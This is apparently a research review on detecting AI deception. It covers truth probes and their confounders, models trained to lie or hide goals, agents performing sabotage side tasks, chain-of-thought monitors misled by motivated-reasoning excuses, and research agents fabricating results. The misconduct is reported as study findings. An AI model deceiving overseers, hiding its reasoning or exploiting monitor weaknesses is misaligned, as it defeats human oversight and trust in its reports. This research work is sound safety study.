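- **Persona belief.** The system prompt states that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
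- **Compliance.** This is the bracket test described earlier, in which only the false answer follows the formatting instruction.

A probe that followed only the competing property would rank the false answers above the true ones and have an AUROC of about 0. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. It has nine rows for the eight earlier probes because one of them appears in two versions.

| Probe's training examples | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
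|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
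| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Six of the nine earlier versions look usable with separate prompts, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94. With a shared persona, the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions falls from 0.862 to 0.438, and Did-You-Lie falls from 0.901 to 0.328, so both tend to rank the false answer as more truthful.

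### Likelihood or compliance?

The likelihood test comes closest to testing plausibility, and most probes do not fail it badly. Did-You-Lie and both versions of the probe trained on statements score at least 0.98, so they do not follow likelihood. The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions leans towards the likelier answer, but its score of 0.399 is far above the 0 that relying only on likelihood would give. The other five score between 0.588 and 0.791. They may combine truth with likelihood, or just detect truth weakly in this setting.

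Even a perfect score warrants some caution, because the quiz prompt states the correct answer just before the model replies. A probe could pass by detecting whether the reply repeats that answer.

Compliance is clearly the stronger confounder. On Llama, eight of the nine versions score below 0.4 on the compliance test, and six score below 0.15. The ninth is the probe mentioned earlier that ranks ordinary role-play answers backwards. Likelihood can't explain all of these low scores, because Did-You-Lie and the chat-format probe scored perfectly on the likelihood test but only 0.141 and 0.105 on compliance.

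The pattern is weaker in the other two models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Nine probe versions on three models give 27 scores for each test. On compliance, 19 of the 27 scores are below 0.5, compared with 7 on persona belief and 6 on likelihood. But on Gemma 4, only four of the nine probe versions score below 0.5 on compliance, so a tester can't assume that a probe will have the same weakness on another model.

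It is less clear that compliance explains the failures with a shared persona. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt has the worst compliance score on Llama, 0.032, but the best shared-persona score of any earlier probe, 0.901. The model may represent breaking a rule about brackets differently from stepping out of character.

A control experiment rules out the explanation that probes fail merely because the model did not generate the prefilled answer in that context. Von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, so that the false answer was the one the model had not generated in that context. Did-You-Lie then scored 0.991, and seven of the nine versions did better than with the shared persona. The probes' performance therefore depends on which answer fits the prompt.

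### Adding instructions to answer falsely

The new probe in the last row is an ordinary logistic regression with different training data. It learns from true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, plus questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt tells the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both "Yes", labelled honest, and "No", labelled deceptive. The model assigns "No" more than 99 percent of the two answers' combined probability, so the true answer is both unlikely and contrary to the instruction.

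A step-by-step comparison on Llama shows how much this addition contributes:

| Version of the probe | Shared persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Statements, read at the last word | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the end-of-turn marker instead | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements placed in a chat | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| With instructions to answer falsely | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement with a shared persona comes from reading a different token. Only the conflicting instructions fix the problem with compliance, and they also remove most of the remaining shared-persona error. The perfect scores on the confounder tests are not very surprising, because the training data breaks the same correlations. The shared-persona scores, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4, are better evidence because the training data contains no characters.

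It is weaker on fictional characters. On Gemma 3, its shared-persona score is only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books, and fictional characters also give the lowest scores on Llama. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models have read so much about these fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one.

### A probe that passed every confounder test

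On Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie scored 1.000 on both likelihood and persona belief, and 0.990 on compliance. On the role-play answers, it scored 1.000 with separate prompts but only 0.171 with a shared persona.

This probe passed the three confounder tests, and anyone who ran only those tests would have approved it. But it ranked most false answers given in character above the true ones, so its failure must come from something the tests do not cover. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounders probably remain.

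Another explanation is that the probe detects whether a statement is insincere for the character the model is playing. If a flat-earther says that the Earth is round, the statement is true but insincere for that character. A perfect detector of this kind of insincerity would score 0 on the shared-persona test. Did-You-Lie asks the model directly whether it lied, so the model may well answer from the character's point of view. The persona-belief test should have caught this, but it gives the model one odd fact about Nora, which is a much weaker prompt than asking it to play a committed flat-earther.

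Cooney and colleagues caution that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case its answer is not a lie under their definition. A result in *Telling FIBS* fits this reading. The paper describes a model trained to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. The probe caught 94 percent of the model's denials to enterprise customers at a 2 percent false alarm rate, but only 2 percent of its denials to free users. The model may not have this goal "in mind" when it talks to free users. Testers who want to catch falsehoods regardless of which character the model is playing have to say so in advance and choose test items accordingly.

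### Perfect aliasing

Simple arithmetic shows why conflicting examples help. Suppose a model's activations contain just two numbers, one for truth with size 1 and one for compliance with size 3. A true, obedient answer has activations (1, 3), and a false, disobedient one has (−1, −3). A probe can separate these two answers perfectly using either number alone.

Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights gives truth and compliance weights in the ratio 1 to 3, because compliance has the larger values and so separates the labels more for the same weight. A true answer that disobeys an instruction, (1, −3), then scores 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8, and the probe classifies it as false. If the training data has equal numbers of obedient and disobedient answers within each label, the fitted weight on compliance is zero.

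Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses the term "perfect aliasing" for the complete overlap of two labels in the training data. Jayabahu demonstrates it with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Training a probe for truth on these conversations is then exactly the same calculation as training one for the prescribed answer, and no amount of further ally data can separate them. With rivals, the two labels are opposites. Since AUROC compares pairs of items with different labels, swapping the labels reverses every comparison, so for the same probe

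$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}}=1-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

Jayabahu rewarded the language model Gemma 2 9B for playing this game until it deceived rivals every time. A truth probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 on rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit, and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth from it.

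It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels, because the mixed training set was also about twice as large (700 conversations against roughly 350). The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. However, the models in this version deceived rivals less reliably.

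Aliasing does not always produce an inverted probe. It means only that the training data can't determine what a probe measures. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the ally-trained probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969 on them.

Testing a probe on more honest examples does not show whether it detects deception either. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B several versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. For one version, two probes both scored 100 percent on held-out conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe trained on that version scored 0.080, while the probe trained on a different version scored 0.986.

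Training a probe to detect lies requires labelled examples of deception, which nobody has for a model that has not yet been caught lying. Researchers can easily create substitutes by telling the model to answer falsely about facts they already know, but these answers may not resemble the lies a model tells without being instructed to.

### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

Sometimes a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a statement is a lie. For example, when a model writes "I do not know the answer", the sentence is a lie only if the model does know it. Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, includes many lies of this kind among its 72,863 responses from four open models. In its hardest part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although the researchers have shown that it knows. A language model that judged the transcripts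 was the best detector on the benchmark overall, but it failed on this part.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies* that a standard probe also did badly there, with an AUROC of 0.12 on Llama 3.3 70B. They also found a shortcut in the data: 125 of Llama's 139 lies deny knowledge, compared with only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. Flagging every denial as a lie gives an AUROC of 0.916 and, like the content-only baselines for other benchmarks, doesn't use the model's activations.

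To remove the shortcut, they kept only the responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They then tested three directions, each computed as a model's average activations when playing deceptive characters minus its average when playing honest ones. These scored between 0.712 and 0.721. The 95 percent range for random directions in the same space extended up to 0.733, so the three directions detected little beyond the wording of a denial.

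A direction based on whether the model knows the answer did somewhat better. Claude Opus, an AI assistant, wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details. The researchers prefilled the same denials after all 120 questions and took the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction. On the identical denials, it scored 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral, both above the range for random directions. It scored barely above that range for Qwen and within it for Gemma, for which the test had only 34 lies.

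Even this test does not isolate the model's knowledge, because the honest and dishonest denials follow different questions. A classifier using only the text could tell the two groups of training questions apart 95 percent of the time, so the direction may partly detect the type of question.

Detectors also do badly on this benchmark at strict thresholds. On its hardest part, a standard probe on Llama's middle layer had an AUROC of 0.936 but caught none of the 139 lies at the threshold that flags 1 percent of the model's answers to ordinary instructions. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold separately for each dataset, to flag 1 percent of its honest answers, none of their six detectors caught even half the lies on any of the four models.

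### Does reading activations beat reading the text?

In 2025, Avi Parrack and colleagues tested what a probe adds to the text by comparing monitors that read only text with monitors that also had a probe's output. *Telling FIBS* counts their work among the studies in which probes did at least as well as text monitors, but describes the overall evidence as mixed. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the Parrack study also confirmed that instruction-pair probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. Those flags add little if the monitor can already identify fiction from the text.

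Two larger comparisons from 2026 disagree, partly because the text monitors saw different things:

| What the detectors had to find | Best probe | Text monitor | What the text monitor read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies by 13 models trained to lie | 0.65 balanced accuracy | 0.82 balanced accuracy | Answers and written reasoning |
| Sabotage steps in SHADE-Arena | 0.987 AUROC | 0.977 AUROC | Actions, without reasoning |
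| Sabotage steps in BashArena | 0.980 AUROC | 0.976 AUROC | Actions, without reasoning |

The first row comes from Cooney and colleagues, who trained models to hold a hidden belief, such as that the user is female, and deny it when asked. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.85 and Did-You-Lie scored 0.81 on models that were only told to lie, but they scored 0.52 and 0.65 on the models trained to hide a belief.

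The comparison favours the text monitor, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. They verified each hidden belief by looking for it in the model's written reasoning, discarded examples where it did not appear, and then had the monitor read the same kind of reasoning. But they had good reason to verify beliefs. They surveyed seven earlier families of models trained to lie and found limited evidence that most of these models believed something other than what they said. A probe that finds no lie may be right if the model has simply learned to repeat a false sentence.

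The two sabotage rows come from *Telling FIBS*, which trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on agents told to carry out a hidden side task. The differences in AUROC are small, but the differences in detection rate at a strict threshold are larger. On the agent with the largest gap, Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than a text monitor when both raised false alarms on 1 percent of harmless steps. The text monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, and several commercial models did poorly because their providers blocked many of the requests. So the result shows that activations can add information beyond the agents' actions, but not that probes beat a monitor that can read everything the agent writes.

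The most direct evidence for reading activations comes from identical denials. *Telling FIBS* compares two models that deny having the same hidden goal, though one of them has it. A monitor given only the denial cannot tell the models apart, but a probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. Some other difference between the models could have helped the probe. Another test avoids this problem by asking a single model about goals it has and goals it lacks. The probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models, but the questions differ in this test, which could also have helped them.

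A trained probe may not be necessary in these cases. The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe. However, the best probes did better than this question at catching sabotage when the threshold was strict.

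Models increasingly reason without writing it down, which gives developers a practical reason to keep working on internal monitors. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider those tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

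## Asking a language model whether a passage is its own

An investigator can also ask the model directly, without a probe, whether it wrote a passage. This is an unusually clean test of origin because the experimenter knows exactly which words the model generated and which ones someone inserted into its turn, and can change the opinion or style of the inserted text without changing its origin. The answer matters because many safety tests rely on such insertions, such as the shared-persona prefill used for lie-detection probes, and a model that notices them may not behave as it normally would.

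A standard language model computes its activations from the text so far, so the same text produces the same activations whoever wrote it. If an experimenter inserted the exact answer that the model was about to give, its activations would be the same as if it had written the answer itself. The model can therefore only judge how plausible it is that it wrote a passage, by comparing the passage with what it would probably have written. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, calls self-recognition "amnesic authorship attribution", meaning that it is based on regularities in the text rather than on recall.

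### Inserted answers to everyday questions

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how well eight models could tell inserted text from their own. They used 1,527 questions, written by GPT-5, about everyday preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions that it answered the same way in all seven wordings (652 for Claude Opus 4.5). They chose low-stakes subjects because a model may reject a harmful passage without realizing that somebody inserted it.

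They inserted text in one of three places:

- **Reasoning.** The start of a train of thought, cut off in mid-sentence for the model to continue.
- **Answer.** The first 25 words or so of a reply, also cut off.
- **Earlier turn.** A complete previous reply, after which the user asks for one final answer.

Each insertion argued for or against the model's usual preference. In the main experiment, the tested model had written the insertions itself, in a separate conversation where the researchers told it which side to take. After the model continued the text, the researchers asked it whether any of the earlier content was inserted and allowed only the answers "me" and "not me".

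Opus 4.5 detected 34 percent of opposing insertions in its reasoning, 35 percent in its answer and 9 percent in an earlier turn, with no false alarms on untampered text. The model can do better than this. When it could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on opposing insertions in its reasoning rose from 72 to 96 percent, and under the strongest prompting it detected 95 percent of them. For earlier turns, balanced accuracy rose from near chance to about 70 percent. Accuracy was lower in every condition when the question did not mention insertion. One of the better prompts told the model to look for unfamiliar phrasing and for conclusions it would not reach, so some of the improvement may come from telling the model to judge by style and content.

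### Noticing an insertion and abandoning it

A model can also drop the inserted position and return to its usual answer, with or without calling the text inserted. Wang and colleagues call this resistance and score it separately. For Opus, the two often came apart:

| Where the opposing text was | Called it inserted but followed it | Returned to its usual answer without calling it inserted |
|---|---|---|
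| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Opus prefers wildflower gardens, but in one conversation an inserted answer, attributed to Opus, praised manicured lawns. Opus switched back to wildflowers but still took the inserted answer for its own, explaining, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued." Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08, so a tester can't use one to estimate the other.

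To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the insertions without changing the position they argued for. The table shows the factor by which each change multiplied the odds of detection or resistance, for the four models that detected insertions at better than chance.

| Model | Detection, if in another model's style | Detection, if against its preference | Resistance, if against its preference |
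|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 (not significant) | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 13.5 |

Style mainly affected whether the Claude models detected an insertion, and had small and inconsistent effects on whether they resisted it. Disagreement mainly affected resistance, raising it strongly in all eight models.

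The third column gives the plausibility leak for inserted text, in log-odds. It is about 0.6 for Opus and Sonnet and 1.3 for Gemini, compared with 1.6 for people watching the Pelosi deepfakes. The author's style made no measurable difference to Gemini's answers, so they look much more like judgements of content. The leak for authentic text can't be calculated, because the researchers discarded every question on which the model sometimes gave its less usual answer, which left the cell for authentic but implausible text empty.

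In a further experiment, the writer of the insertions had five of the model's ordinary replies to imitate. Opus's detection rates fell from 34, 35 and 9 percent to 6, 0 and 0 percent. The text had still been inserted into the conversation, so a model with access to the conversation's real history should have detected it just as often as before.

Very implausible content did not help Opus detect inserted text either. On a set built from 331 questions about ethics and AI safety, its resistance to opposing text in its reasoning rose from 49 to 87 percent, but its balanced accuracy at detecting that text fell from 67 to 53 percent. When Opus objected openly, it blamed the question or called the inserted answer its own mistake.

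Opus's explanations of its detections are less informative than they look. For inserted reasoning, 97 percent of explanations cite unusual structure, mostly the visible tag that marks the text as reasoning, which Opus seldom writes when answering casual questions. But the untampered reasoning in Wang and colleagues' printed examples has the same tag, and Opus did not call its untampered text inserted. The tag may therefore be a justification produced after the detection. For inserted answers, 77 percent of explanations cite the wording and 57 percent cite content that does not suit an AI, such as a taste for chewy gummies.

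### Successful work and hidden tags

The same study used longer transcripts, which contain many more cues. Six models worked on 50 software-repair tasks, and the researchers later showed each model its own transcripts and those of other models. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 80 percent with one wording of the question and 52 percent with another. GPT-5.2 scored between 41 and 58 percent on these transcripts but up to 74 percent on ordinary chats, where Opus stayed close to chance.

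Some models, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful repairs than failed ones, including repairs by other models. Wang and colleagues call this a success bias. When shown a repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had passed its test, Gemini claimed it as its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process," though it had no such memory. Success is a content cue here, because it shows how good the work is and not who did it. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful repairs.

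Hidden formatting changed the answers too. Inspect, the software that ran the tests, stored an identifier with each of GPT-5.2's messages. When the researchers reloaded the saved transcripts, Inspect turned these identifiers into tags that the tested model received but the transcript viewer did not show. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the messages. Removing them shifted its answers by 24 percentage points on chats. On software tasks, the shift was about 8 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance with 47 transcripts in each version. Testers can catch hidden formatting like this by checking the raw request sent to the model.

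In the study, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88 percent of transcripts in which an AI agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. It is difficult to get Opus to misbehave like this by itself, so the study had no authentic transcripts from which to measure false alarms. This makes the figure hard to interpret, because a model that answered "not me" to all misconduct, including its own, could produce the same result.

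For a more controlled comparison, the researchers replaced single replies in 198 existing conversations and asked 14 models how likely it was that somebody had inserted the reply. Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, 0.80. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 0.34 and 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means they tended to rate original replies as more likely to have been inserted than the replacements. The conversations came from public datasets, so this test measures how well a model judges whether a reply fits its surroundings, and a model could do well without recognising its own writing. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

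### Do models notice when somebody changes their words?

Results on harmful requests support the view that models judge insertions by content. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on replies whose openings the researchers had inserted. When asked whether they had meant to say the reply, the models said yes for 25.3 percent of the replies in which the insertion had changed whether the model refused. When they disowned a reply, they mostly cited safety, and their ability to tell inserted from ordinary replies depended largely on internal signals related to refusal. When asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not there was an insertion. A model's answer to one form of the question therefore does not reliably predict its answer to another.

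Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, waited for a model to write "the", replaced it with another word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and made the model continue from there. Each of 19 open-weight models answered 100 factual questions with 101 different substitutes. After a swap, every model assigned lower probabilities to its own next words than in a normal answer. Depending on the model, 1 to 46 percent of replies remarked on the odd word, but fewer than 0.1 percent stated that somebody had substituted a word.

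The models usually came up with an innocent explanation for the odd word. After one swap, Qwen2.5-72B wrote that it had meant to say something other than "Rowboat" and added, "My mistake!" In other replies, the models blamed a typo in the user's question or called the word a joke.

The rise in surprise does not show that the models recognised interference, because a misplaced "canoe" makes the following words harder to predict whoever wrote it. The experiment had no comparison in which a model produced an equally odd word by itself. The figure of 0.1 percent may also be too low. The program kept replacing "the" throughout the reply, so a model that tried to name the missing word would have had that word replaced too, and one reply came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern".

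### Recognising one's own writing

Other studies present the passage outside the model's own turn and ask the model whether it wrote it. In Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), *Style, Not Self*, five models judged whether they had written short Python programs. When they saw one program at a time, their balanced accuracy was between 49 and 58 percent. GPT-5 never claimed to have written a program in 1,668 attempts, yet its raw accuracy was above 60 percent because two thirds of the programs came from other models.

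When the models had to choose between two programs, their accuracy depended mostly on whose program was longer (r = 0.93 across 14 pairings). GPT-5 picked its own program over Grok 4 Fast's 82 percent of the time, but always choosing the longer program would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. After Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments, documentation and type labels and renamed the variables, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 45 percent. A simple trained classifier still identified GPT-5's programs 94 percent of the time, so the programs still contained traces of their author that asking GPT-5 did not reveal.

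*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat more optimistic results. The researchers tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions and code. The models tended to claim whichever text they rated as better, so they identified their own text well against weaker writers but did worse than chance against stronger ones. Success bias may be an example of this. But when the researchers estimated accuracy against an equally strong writer, 21 of 23 model configurations were above chance at picking their own text from a pair. The models therefore seem to use cues besides quality, although the study did not control for length or correctness, and length explained most of the results on code.

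### Is there any access to the history of the text?

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides the best evidence that models use more than style. When asked to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, Llama 3.1 70B tended to settle on a particular food before writing its first word. If G. and Lindsey inserted an opening about haggis, the model could report the insertion. They took the opening from the model's own answer to a request to describe haggis, so the model probably did not detect it by an unfamiliar style.

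They then replaced the activations stored for the original request with activations from the request about haggis, without changing the answer. The model largely stopped reporting that the answer had been inserted. In four of the five subject areas tested, the probability of such a report fell from at least 56 percent to below 1 percent. In all eight areas tested, the reverse replacement could make the model disown answers it had freely written. So the model's report depends on comparing the answer with an intention stored in the request's activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check and suggests that it could explain how models recognise their own output.

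This is a much better cue than length or polish, but it doesn't show who actually wrote the answer. The model forms the intention from the request, regardless of who then writes the answer. It should therefore accept an inserted answer that matches the intention, and it could mistake its own answer for an insertion if that answer drifted from the intention by chance. The experiment also used only one model and a few simple requests, and G. and Lindsey leave open how models combine this comparison with style and other cues.

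Another study of the same model, G. (2026), *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, comes close to a crossed test. Llama judged one-sentence news summaries, about 30 of each kind, and the table gives the probability that it claimed them as its own. The base model is Llama before its training as an assistant.

| | Typical of the assistant's writing | Untypical |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama wrote it** | Normal settings: 0.85–0.88 | Writing as a pirate: 0.05 |
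| **Another author** | Base model: similarly high | People: near zero |

Llama did not attribute its own pirate summaries to itself, but it did attribute the base model's. It also attributed far fewer of its own summaries to itself when G. made its choice of words extremely random. These errors would be expected if Llama were judging whether it could have written a passage rather than whether it had. But predictability alone can't explain the answers, because Llama also didn't attribute to itself famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which it could predict almost perfectly.

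The chat format labels each turn with its supposed author, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models' internal representation of who wrote a passage can depend more on its style than on its label. None of these studies shows a model checking the actual history of a passage. A tester who needs that history should get it from the log of what the model generated.

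## Monitors that read an AI agent's reasoning and reports

Logs of an agent's actions can run to thousands of lines, so developers often use a second language model as a monitor. Some monitors read the agent's chain of thought, which may contain a plan to break a rule. Reading it helps less if the agent also writes a convincing excuse there.

### Excuses in the chain of thought

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether excuses mislead a monitor. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, to behave one way and then gave it written principles that required the opposite. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests and then told it to avoid harm. In the other four, they rewarded it for recommending one of two options, such as the one whose benefit comes later, and then told it to prefer the other. Each setting had about 60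 test questions.

As training went on, the model broke the principles more often, and its reasoning increasingly distorted them to fit its answer. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner starts with a conclusion and emphasizes whatever supports it. In one case, the model concluded that a racist essay would benefit society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. Such reasoning can accurately record how the model reached its answer and still mislead a reader.

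The monitor was the original version of the same small model. Howe and Carroll asked it whether each answer followed the principles, once with the reasoning and once without. They counted the violations it caught from the answer alone but approved when it also saw the reasoning. This count rose during training in all five settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable model that reasons before it judges, made the same mistake on at most 2 of about 60 questions, however long the small model had been trained.

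This is a swap test because the answer stays the same, and it shows that an excuse can change the monitor's verdict. It is weaker evidence about how much harm the reasoning does overall. Howe and Carroll counted changes in only one direction, so their count leaves out any violations that the reasoning helped the monitor catch. Some of the rise in the count is also expected if the model breaks its principles more often, because the monitor then has more violations to misjudge. The share of violations misjudged would have been more informative than the number.

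Using the larger monitor for everything would be expensive. A cheaper monitor could pass suspicious cases to a better one, but Howe and Carroll point out that a cheaper monitor that accepts the agent's excuse is unlikely to pass the case on.

### False alarms over honest reflection

Monitors also make the opposite error. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (CoT means chain of thought), Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and ethics. They added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a data field containing the supposed solution. The monitor was meant to flag models that followed the hint and pass those that resisted it.

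In one example, a model worked out that the answer was B, saw that the data field gave C, considered whether the field was wrong, and stayed with B. The monitor still flagged it for relying on the field. Another model answered D where planted code gave C, and the monitor counted the disagreement against it, as if the planted answer were correct. A third model wrote out its reasoning on a chemistry problem, and the monitor called its hesitation circular reasoning.

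How often this happens is harder to establish. Yang and colleagues report an "over-sensitivity" of 54.7 percent for the responses of one model, Qwen3-14B. They calculated this figure by multiplying the share of responses that the monitor flagged by the share in which the model kept its original answer, rather than by counting false alarms. The product equals the share of responses with both properties only if the monitor was equally likely to flag a response whether or not the model had kept its answer, which would make the monitor useless.

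The true figure can't be much lower, though. Two shares whose product is 0.547 add up to at least 1.48, so they must overlap in at least about 48 percent of responses. The exact minimum is slightly lower because the published figure is an average over eight kinds of hint. So in roughly half of all responses, or more, the monitor flagged the response even though the model had kept its answer. Some of those flags may have been fair, because the monitor's instructions covered any misconduct, including guessing an answer and inventing a justification afterwards.

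The main monitor in this study was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same model that Howe and Carroll found hard to mislead. A monitor that flags nearly everything is hard to mislead, so its success in their experiment means little unless we know how often it wrongly flagged answers that did follow the principles. Some evidence suggests it was discriminating in that experiment. When Howe and Carroll had it rate how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale, 46 of 50 ratings were within one point of a researcher's. The two studies used different prompts, which may be enough to explain the difference.

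Yang and colleagues also compared several monitors on the same material. GPT-4o mini raised the most false alarms and missed little, while GPT-5 nano did the reverse. Their combined score for the two kinds of error isn't much help in judging which monitor is better. If models follow a quarter of the hints, a monitor that never flags anything scores about 86 out of 100, and none of the five monitors averages more than 85.

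### What a reviewer can learn from the paper alone

A research agent's finished paper usually comes without its reasoning, and a small omission can be invisible. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that analysed the water balance of large river basins. The agent skipped the step that weights each area by how much of it is land, but it produced a polished figure with values within a few percent of the reference, and nothing in the output revealed the omission.

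*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an AI reviewer who sees only a paper's text cannot tell when it doesn't match the actual results, even if the agent invented every ablation study (an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes). In Jiang, Feng and colleagues' *BadScientist* (2025), language-model reviewers accepted many invented papers and detected them little better than chance. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that auditors looking for four kinds of flaw in AI-written research were close to chance with the paper alone and did significantly better with the logs and code. Outsiders often lack the logs. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, 83 percent of AI-scientist systems release code but only 38 percent release the random seeds and execution traces.

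*TAB-AUDIT* (2026) reports more promising results for papers without logs. Its method uses a language model's probabilities to measure the mismatch between the text and the numbers in a table. It identified papers with AI-fabricated tables at a high rate, with few false alarms. It would probably have more trouble detecting a real number in the wrong row, because the table would still look normal.

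### An audit of 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on 15 follow-ups that scientists had proposed to their own computational papers. Each agent attempted every follow-up, and GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 resulting papers against a list of criteria, with access to the agents' code and logs. Only 21 passed the integrity audit: 11 by GPT-6 Astra itself, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the 114 failures to claims of work the agent never did, mismatches between the paper and its code, and numbers that contradict the logs.

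Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, broke the failures down by criterion. The audit applied 2,376 integrity criteria, about 18 per paper, and the papers failed 469 of them. Because one failure was enough to fail the audit, a paper could meet most of its criteria and still be among the 114 that failed. Papers failed 52 percent of the criteria on whether the paper matched the code, 38 percent of those on tracing numbers to their source, and about 1 percent of those on overt cheating, such as writing a desired result directly into the code. Typical failures were claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repeats when the agent ran nine.

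The pass rate also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 apply the same criteria to 30 of the papers. It passed 12 of them, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Nobody has established which judge is closer to a human expert's judgment.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

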